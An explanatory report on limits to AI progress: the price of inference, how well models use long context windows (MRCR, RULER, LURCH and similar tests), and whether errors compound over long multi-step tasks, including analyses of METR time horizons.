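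The best evidence against Naam is OpenAI's announcement that around 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That is equivalent to one agent working for a hundred years. Naam answers that we can't infer from the number of agents how much the additional ones contributed. He is right that a single run can't settle this, because nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would also have succeeded. But the result makes it harder to claim that large teams are useful only for easy work. Mathematics may suit large teams unusually well, though, since one agent can check another's proof.

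Noah Smith, the economics writer who republished the essay, doubts that the question matters much while the underlying models keep improving steadily. A better model raises p for every agent at once. If p rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a thousand attempts achieve what would have taken a million before.

The supply of agents is unlikely to be the main constraint. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. In an analysis of limits to parallel research, Epoch AI argues that forecasts of rapid progress also need to account for how much research effort anyone can use at once. It still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, though such limits could delay it.

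### The price of a completed task

A company pays for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model. Ord therefore expects that shifting from larger training runs to longer answers will make AI persistently more expensive to use. Epoch AI agrees that extra inference compute is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks that a model can solve at all. But it disagrees that the added expense will last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

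Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends. The price of achieving a given benchmark result fell about five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms and most of the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. But the price of running the frontier models of the day on those benchmarks rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because today's capability will soon be much cheaper even though always using the best model may cost more every year.

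How soon depends on which estimate one believes. The table shows how long a hundredfold fall in price would take.

| Estimate | Fall in price | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cheapest way to reach a given result | 13-fold a year | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of a given benchmark result | 5- to 10-fold a year | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms only | 3-fold a year | 4.2 years |
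| Zhu, list price per token at equal capability | 40% a year | 9 years |

The last row comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses 21,024 list prices from 86 providers. The fall is slower partly because the paper follows prices across the whole market, while the other estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. The whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of it happened in two months of 2025, and there was no fall from January to July 2026.

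The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and a model that reasons for longer uses more. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per task but withdrew the first version's result in November. That result relied on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the revised estimates could not show whether the price per task had risen or fallen. The study covers too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's thirteenfold figure.

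Rising bills are less worrying if the tasks are also getting bigger. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that an agent doing a day's work will use more tokens than one doing an hour's, just as a person would charge more. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably doesn't depend on spending ever more compute on tasks of the same size. In a separate analysis, it estimates that frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved.

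That figure leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose a task would take a person ten hours at $100 an hour. At 3% of the human cost, a model's attempt costs $30. If half of all attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, a success takes two attempts on average, or $60. If an expert at the same hourly rate needs an hour to judge each attempt, the total is $260, more than three quarters of it for checking. An automatic test would remove most of the checking cost.

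### Money, hardware and checkable tasks

The fifth premise is false as stated. Models have improved a great deal through methods that need little new human-written text, and even Yue and colleagues' results leave room for much more improvement. Developers still need pretraining, because a better base model starts with a higher p on hard problems and seems to have a higher ceiling.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning mostly replace the shortage of text with a need for money, chips and electricity. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing capacity in the near future if current trends continue, which would drive up the price of frontier models. It also expects smaller, cheaper models to catch up quickly with today's frontier models, so the shortage would slow progress in the best models more than in the ones most people use.

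The limit set by the supply of checkable tasks is harder to predict. Developers can write more programming tests and formal proofs, and they can pay experts to grade other work, though this is slow and expensive. Cheaper computing does little to help with tasks on which experts disagree or whose results take years to arrive. If this limit slows progress, it should affect those tasks first, while scores in mathematics and programming are still rising.

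## How well models use long inputs

When a model reasons for longer or works through a task in many steps, its own output fills more of the context window. A model that uses long inputs poorly will therefore gain less from extra inference compute. This has been a problem because for years models accepted much longer inputs than they could use well.

The leading models of November 2026 accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a context window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1.05 million for OpenAI's model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Advertised context windows have hardly grown since Google offered a million tokens with Gemini 1.5 in early 2024, but how well models use long inputs has changed much more.

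### Effective context length

A model's effective context length is the input length up to which it still performs a given task to a stated standard. Unlike the context window, it varies with the task and the standard.

A claim that a model can use only some fraction of its input window means little without the task and the pass mark. The website CodingFleet has collected scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on inputs of up to about a million tokens. The model found a single planted sentence 96% of the time. It scored 74% when it had to pick the right item from eight very similar ones, and 45% on a test of following links through a long list. With a pass mark of 90%, its effective length was at least a million tokens for the first task and less than that for the other two. With a pass mark of 70%, it would reach a million for the second task as well.

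### Why long inputs are harder

In a transformer, the calculation at each token gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it seems. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and a token with a larger weight contributes more to the result. Suppose that one token matters, that its score is higher by s than the scores of n other tokens, and that those others all score the same. Its weight is then:

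weight = e^s / (e^s + n)

If s is 10, the relevant token's weight is 96% among a thousand other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. The weight falls because the total is divided among many more tokens, even though the relevant token is just as relevant.

In principle, training can counteract this. To keep the weight at one half, s has to equal the natural logarithm of n, which is 6.9 for a thousand other tokens and 13.8 for a million. The model therefore has to separate relevant from irrelevant text about twice as sharply when the input is a thousand times as long. This is much harder when the input contains passages that closely resemble the right one. Real models also make many such calculations in parallel, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

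Long inputs also require much more computation. With standard attention, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the input's length, so an input ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, the comparisons would take about half as much computation as everything else at 100,000 tokens, and about five times as much at a million. This makes both training on long inputs and using them expensive. Some companies charge a higher rate for long inputs. According to TrustList, the input price doubles for requests to GPT-6.2 Astra with more than 272,000 input tokens, so 900,000 tokens cost $14.40 instead of $7.20. Anthropic charges its standard rate across the whole context window of Claude Fable 5.2.

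Suitable training text is also scarce. By Villalobos and colleagues' figures, the average web page has at most about 4,000 tokens before any cleaning, and a million tokens is the length of four average books from Harvard's collection. A developer can join short documents together to fill the context window, but the first document then doesn't help predict the text of the last. Even in a long novel, the previous page usually helps more than the first chapter in predicting the next word. A model therefore gains little during pretraining by learning to use distant text.

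The last difficulty is representing the order of tokens. Most current models rotate the numbers that represent each token by an angle proportional to its position, so that the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. A model trained on inputs of 8,000 tokens has not been trained on distances of 100,000. Developers can fit the longer range into the original one by dividing all positions by 12.5, but neighbouring tokens are then only 0.08 positions apart, which makes their order harder to tell. More careful methods compress some rotations less than others, and developers usually follow them with training on long inputs.

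Large distances between tokens are also rare within the range a model trained on. Even when a document fills the whole context window, only a quarter of all pairs of tokens are more than half a window apart, and most documents don't fill it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could use only about 64,000 tokens effectively after training on inputs of up to 128,000. The rarity of large distances in training may help explain this.

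### From a planted sentence to a maze of links

The oldest common test hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text. A tester might put "The key to the greenhouse is under the blue pot" in the middle of several annual reports and ask where the key to the greenhouse is. This checks only whether the model can retrieve information from a given position in the input. The test is easy because the question and the sentence share unusual words and nothing else in the text looks like an answer. Mai and Attia (2025) note in *HELM Long Context* that early models with long context windows still failed it.

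In "Lost in the Middle" (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the document came first, 54% when it came tenth and 63% when it came last. It answered 56% correctly with no documents, so providing them did not help when the answer was in the middle.

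RULER (2024) made the tasks more varied, with 13 in four categories: retrieval, tracing a chain of references, aggregation and question answering. In a chain task, the text might state in widely separated places that A equals 7, B equals A and C equals B, and the model must then name the variables that equal 7. RULER's developers set the pass mark at an older model's score on 4,000 tokens. According to the summary in *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026), the effective length of most models rarely exceeded half the length their developers claimed.

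NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, avoids using the same words in the question and the planted sentence. In one example, the planted sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model can't find the sentence by matching words and has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99% on short inputs and 70% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window. Models had evidently succeeded on earlier planted-sentence tests partly by matching words.

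These tests often become harder in other ways as the input grows, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of length. Chroma's "Context Rot" (2025) kept the tasks as simple as possible while the input got longer. In one, 18 models had to copy out a long run of the same word with a single different word somewhere in it. Their accuracy fell unevenly as the run got longer. Chroma sells database software for retrieving passages, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) uses a similar design, adding irrelevant text while keeping the question and the evidence the same. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) finds that models perform worse on longer inputs even when they retrieve everything they need.

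MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a long artificial conversation in which the user repeats the same request. In the version with eight "needles", the user might ask for a poem about tapirs eight times, among many other requests, and then ask for the third one again. Because all eight poems are about tapirs, the model has to keep track of their order as well as find them.

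GraphWalks fills the input with thousands of links between meaningless labels, such as "a3 leads to f9". The model might have to list every label exactly two steps from a3. To do this, it must find every link that starts at a3, then every link that starts at the labels those lead to. No single passage contains the answer, and the second search depends on the result of the first.

### Scores at short and long lengths

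MRCR is best for comparing generations, because developers have reported the eight-needle version for many models. R&D World warns that results from earlier versions are not comparable. In the table, the figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from CodingFleet, which credits OpenAI, and those for the next two models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Claude figures come from AllThings.How, which cites Anthropic's documentation.

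| Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score at up to 1 million tokens | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% (4,000–8,000 tokens) | 36.6% | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% (4,000–8,000 tokens) | 74.0% | 24.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% | 17.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% | 27.0 |

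Every model in the table still did worse on the longest inputs, but the drop shrank in OpenAI's newer models. It went from 61 points for GPT-5.4 to 24 for GPT-5.5 over the same range of lengths, and from 18 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does not give a score for GPT-6 Astra on very short inputs, but no score can exceed 100%, so its score cannot have dropped by more than 3.7 points between any shorter length and the longest.

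By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse than Opus 4.6 at both lengths, although its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. Ability with long inputs evidently doesn't improve automatically with other abilities. Small differences in scores also mean little, since The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reported 76% for Opus 4.6 at launch, two points less than the later figure.

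The best score at a million tokens has still risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.3% in November 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, scored 18.5%. GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3% in September 2026. The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem with language models.

MRCR alone can't establish that, because it mostly tests finding and counting. Results on GraphWalks, which needs more reasoning, have improved too, although the comparison is rougher. At a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 45.4% on listing the labels a set number of steps away from a given one, and 58.5% on the easier task of listing the labels that lead directly to it. According to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, Google reports 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, on inputs of 256,000 to a million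 tokens. Some of those inputs are shorter than GPT-5.5's, but if half the questions used the longer inputs, Gemini must have scored at least 90% on them even if it got all the others right.

All these results come from tests that developers can train for. Programs generate the questions and check the answers for both MRCR and GraphWalks, so a developer can produce unlimited practice material of the same kind and use it for reinforcement learning. That would be a legitimate way to teach a useful skill, but a model could become excellent at these tests and remain mediocre at reading contracts. The companies also ran the tests on their own models.

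### An independent test on real documents

Qin, Barker and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh built a benchmark called LURCH from existing questions about real material, including scientific articles and financial documents. It has 6,550 questions, with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They removed questions that a model could answer without the documents. They then measured three properties of each question besides input length.

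Scope is the share of the input that the model needs. Dispersion is the share of the unneeded text that lies between the first and last needed passages. Reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

In an input of 100,000 tokens, a question that depends on two passages of 500 tokens each has a scope of 1%, wherever the passages are. Its dispersion is about 1% if 1,000 tokens separate the passages and 81% if 80,000 do. If the question asks which of two companies had the higher revenue, looking up both figures takes one level of depth, because neither lookup depends on the other, and comparing them adds a second.

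The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. As inputs got longer, all four models' scores fell sharply on questions with widely scattered evidence but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was in one place. At a fixed length, greater scope, dispersion and depth were each associated with lower scores. Doubling the depth was associated with about as large a drop as doubling the length. Questions with moderately high values on all three properties were harder than those with an extreme value on one.

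The median share of the input that the models needed was 0.66%. At the median length of 103,000 tokens, that is about 680 tokens, or roughly a page. So the models failed because they had trouble connecting a few sentences across a lot of other text, not because they had too much relevant material to absorb.

The results are associations, and questions with scattered evidence may also be harder in ways that nobody measured. Depth is a particularly rough measure because two language models estimated it and agreed exactly on only 66% of questions. The test also didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model. It shows that some 2026 models still did worse on realistic questions as inputs got longer, but a single round of testing can't show whether the decline is smaller than it was a year or two earlier. The evidence for a smaller decline comes from the artificial tests.

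### Ways round the limit

Developers often avoid long inputs instead of making models better at them. The oldest way is retrieval, in which a search program selects a few relevant passages and gives the model only those. This takes little computation and works well when the answer is in one place. But the search has to select the relevant passages before anyone has worked out the answer. If a question needs ten passages and the search has a 95% chance of finding each one, it finds all ten only about 60% of the time. Retrieval also works poorly for questions about a whole document, such as whether a contract contains any clause that limits liability, because a failed search doesn't prove that no such clause exists.

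Another method is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI admits that each round of compaction can drop details, such as why an attempted repair failed. An agent that has lost this detail may try the same repair again. After several rounds, the model is working from a summary of a summary and can't recover what earlier rounds left out. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes the model's compaction as reliable in long sessions but gives no measurement of what the summaries lose. Compaction can still be very useful, and it was part of the harness GPT-6 Astra used to score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

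A model can also keep notes outside the window. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can write notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. This avoids the repeated compression, and little is lost permanently. But the model will search only if it detects that something is missing, and an error in the notes can cause new mistakes each time the model rereads it.

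Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long inputs by skipping most of the comparisons between tokens. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google's description of one of its open models, lists a context window of 256,000 tokens but a "sliding window" of 1,024 in many of the model's layers. Those layers compare each token with only the 1,024 most recent ones. For a full input, they make about 125 times fewer comparisons than standard attention would. Other layers cover the whole input, so the model can still use distant text, but it has fewer opportunities to do so.

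In *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), the start-up Subquadratic goes further, claiming a window of 4 million tokens and a constant amount of computation per token, however long the input. By its own figures, the model scores 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, which would have been out of reach for any model when RULER appeared. It scores 68% on LongBench v2, which asks four-option questions about long real documents, so guessing alone would get 25%. The lower score may have little to do with sparse attention, since many of those questions are hard at any length, but it does show that a high score on RULER doesn't guarantee good answers about real documents. In general, a model with sparse attention may skip a comparison that turns out to matter, most likely when a passage's importance becomes clear only later in the text.

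### A weakness that is shrinking

On the tests that allow a comparison at the same input length, the best models have improved quickly, and much of the improvement came within a single year. Trouble with long inputs therefore does not by itself show that progress is slowing. None of the causes of worse performance on longer inputs sets a fixed limit. Training can teach a model to give more weight to relevant text, sparse attention reduces the computation needed, and developers can generate long practice tasks even though people write few documents of a million tokens.

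The critics are right that the size of a model's context window is a poor guide to how well the model uses long inputs. Length still hurts most on questions such as whether any two clauses in 200,000 tokens of contracts contradict each other, and the person asking has no easy way to notice a missed clause. This weakness has lasted through several generations of models. It would become evidence of a slowdown if scores on tests with evidence scattered through real documents, as in LURCH, stayed flat from one generation to the next.

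## Whether errors accumulate over many steps

A task with many steps gives a model many chances to go wrong, even if it makes perfect use of its input. Yann LeCun based the best-known mathematical argument against language models on this observation. He presented it in a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it, including those it has already generated.

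LeCun also set out the argument in an online thread, which the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer off every path that leads to a correct one. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability:

probability of success = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, a 500-token answer 0.7% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller, but he thinks only a non-autoregressive model could avoid the problem. Others apply the same formula to the steps of a longer task, such as the commands an agent runs.

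### Independent, constant and beyond repair

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is correct and that the open question is whether real systems meet its assumptions. The usual reading of the formula rests on three assumptions.

The first assumption is that errors are independent. LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% per step on half of its tasks and makes no errors on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of tasks with 100 steps and 50% of those with 1,000. From that average, the formula would give 37% and 0.004%. In Majumdar's (2026) *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, how fast reliability falls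 likewise depends on how strongly the tokens of an answer are correlated. He also argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, but part of that ceiling comes from missing context, which a user can supply.

The second assumption is that the error rate stays constant. If the rate started at 1% per step and halved every 100 steps, the chance of success would never fall below about 23%, however long the task. If the rate rose, long tasks would fail more often than the formula predicts.

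The third assumption is that models never correct their errors. Reasoning models make this hard to believe. Without corrections, a model that is right 90% of the time after 10,000 tokens of reasoning could average only one fatal error in about 95,000 tokens. Yet such reasoning often contains plain mistakes that the model corrects a few lines later. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten would complete 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if it corrected none.

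LeCun's definition partly allows for this, since a token counts as an error only if no correct answer can follow it. But e is then the rate of unrecoverable errors alone, and nobody has shown that these are common enough to make long outputs unreliable. Their rate also depends on the task, because an agent can rerun a program's tests after a bad edit but can't take back an email it has sent.

### Small gains per step, large gains in length

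Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept the pessimistic assumptions for the sake of argument and turn the formula round. If p is the accuracy per step, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has this many steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
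| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task it can complete grows tenfold, yet on a chart of single-step scores progress would seem to have almost stopped. For task length to double every seven months, the error rate per step has to halve every seven months, and each halving adds only half as many points to accuracy as the one before.

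The formula shows how much a smaller error rate would help, but not how hard it is to achieve. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues that scaling laws make the resources required prohibitive, at least for the reliability that science demands. The reducible part of the loss halves with every fifty- to hundredfold increase in compute. If the error rate per step fell in the same way, doubling the length of tasks would take roughly two to three years at the recent fivefold growth in compute per year. Horizons have been doubling every few months. So either the error rate falls much faster than the loss, or the gains come mostly from something other than larger training runs, such as reinforcement learning and better repair. The paper's argument may therefore be correct for scaling alone but still be a poor forecast of overall progress.

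### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models have a constant error rate. They wanted a task that required no planning or specialist knowledge, so that any failure would come from carrying out the steps. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any working first.

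All the models except the two smallest, which had 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That means it averaged at most about 95% accuracy per turn, so its accuracy must have dropped after the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although models a third of their size already did well on the first turn.

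The drop might have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so a conversation of this length hardly affected them. But every model made more new errors as the share of errors in its history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning, and greater model size did not reduce it.

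A likely explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text as it began. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, notes that a model keeps no hidden state between tokens and computes each one from the text so far. After a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation. LeCun's formula is too optimistic for such a model, because each error makes the next one more likely.

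Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. The set-up also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, and they did not refer back to their old answers. Removing the history helped the other models too, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem.

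A final experiment measured how many numbers models could add in a single turn with 80% accuracy. Without writing out its working, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not add more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the models corrected none of their errors, these results imply about one error in 540 steps for Gemini and one in 9,750 for GPT-5.

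A short program could do these sums perfectly, so the absolute numbers have little practical meaning. The researchers say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Apple's puzzles

The debate over whether such failures reveal a limit to reasoning is older. In the 2023 paper *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but almost never multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly. They argued that models match patterns from training instead of following a procedure, and that errors in early steps spread to later ones. Those models are long obsolete, but Apple researchers revived the argument in a 2025 paper.

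Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In a river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks. The researchers compared each reasoning model with a version of the same model, or a similar model, that answers directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3.

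On the easiest puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models scored higher. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning lets models solve harder puzzles before they fail completely, but that both kinds have the same fundamental limit.

A collapse of this kind can happen without such a limit. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. A model with a constant accuracy of 99.9% per move would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks (127 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves). Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's results this way, as errors in carrying out a correct procedure. But a constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. Shojaee and colleagues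 reported about a hundred correct moves in a row on the Tower of Hanoi but only a handful on river crossing, so some moves must be much harder than others.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticized the experiment's design. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus, which he credits with most of the writing. He later described it as a joke that went viral, but it makes three serious points. First, a full list of moves for a large tower can exceed a model's output token limit. Second, river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the scoring counted those cases as failures. Third, when Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several wrote a correct one.

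The last point shows that the models knew the method, which few people doubted, but not that they could carry it out. In a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that output limits no longer mattered. The models still began to fail at around eight disks. The critics were right about river crossing. Once the researchers removed the unsolvable cases, models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs.

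Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how they split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, several fresh copies of a small model received the strategy and the current position, then voted. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and errors are independent, at least two out of three are wrong only 0.03% of the time. The number of steps that can be completed with an even chance of no error then rises from 69 to about 2,300. Using fresh copies also keeps the model from seeing earlier mistakes. The result shows that a system built on an autoregressive model can get through a million steps, but it is little evidence about planning, since people supplied the strategy and ordinary software kept track of the disks.

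### Do agents have a half-life?

Puzzles have steps that one can count. For real tasks, researchers use the time that a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then declines like radioactivity:

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

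Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, which equals METR's 50% time horizon. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should always be about 32% of its 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates on its older set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relayed the figures for o3 and GPT-5.

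| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

All three models failed on short tasks more often than the half-life predicts. With a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks twice as long as GPT-5 could, but with an 80% success rate, its tasks were hardly longer.

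Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that adds a second number, k, to the formula:

probability of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The risk of failure per minute is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For AI agents k was around 0.6, and for people 0.37. An agent would then be most likely to fail early, and its risk would be lower once it had survived the first hour. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 15% of the 50% horizon, or 21 minutes for GPT-5, which is close to the measured value. For Claude Opus 4.5 it should be 44 minutes, still well above the measured 27. Ord is puzzled by the Opus 4.5 result and suspects noise.

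Noise could account for much of the gap. METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty hours, and a half-life at the low end, just under two hours, would predict an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes. The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also pushed the two horizons apart. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a small change in the success rate can move an 80% horizon a long way within that range.

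These uncertainties grow as the required success rate rises. If a model has a 50% horizon of twelve hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a failure rate that falls over time, with k = 0.6, implies 37 seconds. The type of curve METR uses gives a third answer, and Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right. A company that needs 99% reliability can therefore learn almost nothing from the 50% horizon.

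### Hard tasks or unlucky runs

A falling risk of failure could explain the gap between the two horizons, but so could differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failure per minute within each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is three hours and its 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a ratio of 22%, which is almost exactly the ratio measured for o3. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on later are mostly easy ones, and the overall risk seems to decline even though it stays constant within each task.

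Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point. A curve of success against task length, however precise, can't show that the risk of failure declines over the course of a task, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising risk can produce the same curve. This weakens Ord's reason for changing his mind.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If the risk of error is constant over time, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at an equally hard two-hour task. By the same reasoning, the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In another analysis he cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected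 if the runs were independent.

Zhao's own estimates suggest that, if anything, risk rises as a task goes on. When he compared only runs from different batches, his confidence intervals ruled out a constant or declining risk for all five leading models in METR's older data, but for only three of five in the newer data. When he kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, the intervals did not rule this out for any of ten leading models. The results also depend on assumptions that he says cannot be checked against the data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

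Rising risk could mean that mistakes lead to further mistakes, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. But risk could also rise without any build-up of errors, if an eight-hour task is more than eight times as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. METR's data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task, cutting it off at several points, and planting errors to see whether the agents recover.

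If agents' failures were mostly bad luck, a second attempt would often succeed. If they mostly depend on the task, a second attempt will probably fail too, but a company can find out which tasks an agent handles and rely on it for those.

### Long tasks in 2026

The 80% horizon has grown quickly since Claude Opus 4.5, when it was 27 minutes. Estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, range from just over three hours to Naam's four hours. METR changed its tasks between the two models, so their figures are not exactly comparable. But METR has many more tasks that take a few hours than tasks that take sixteen or more, so Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is more trustworthy than its 50% horizon.

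Agents have also completed some projects much longer than anything in METR's collection, such as the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A port suits them well because they can check the new version against the old one at every stage and catch errors before they accumulate. Tasks on an ordinary computer desktop offer fewer such checks. OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to the OSWorld test, had a full-completion rate of only 20.6% at launch. An agent that got 95% of steps right and never corrected a mistake would score about the same on tasks of 31 steps.

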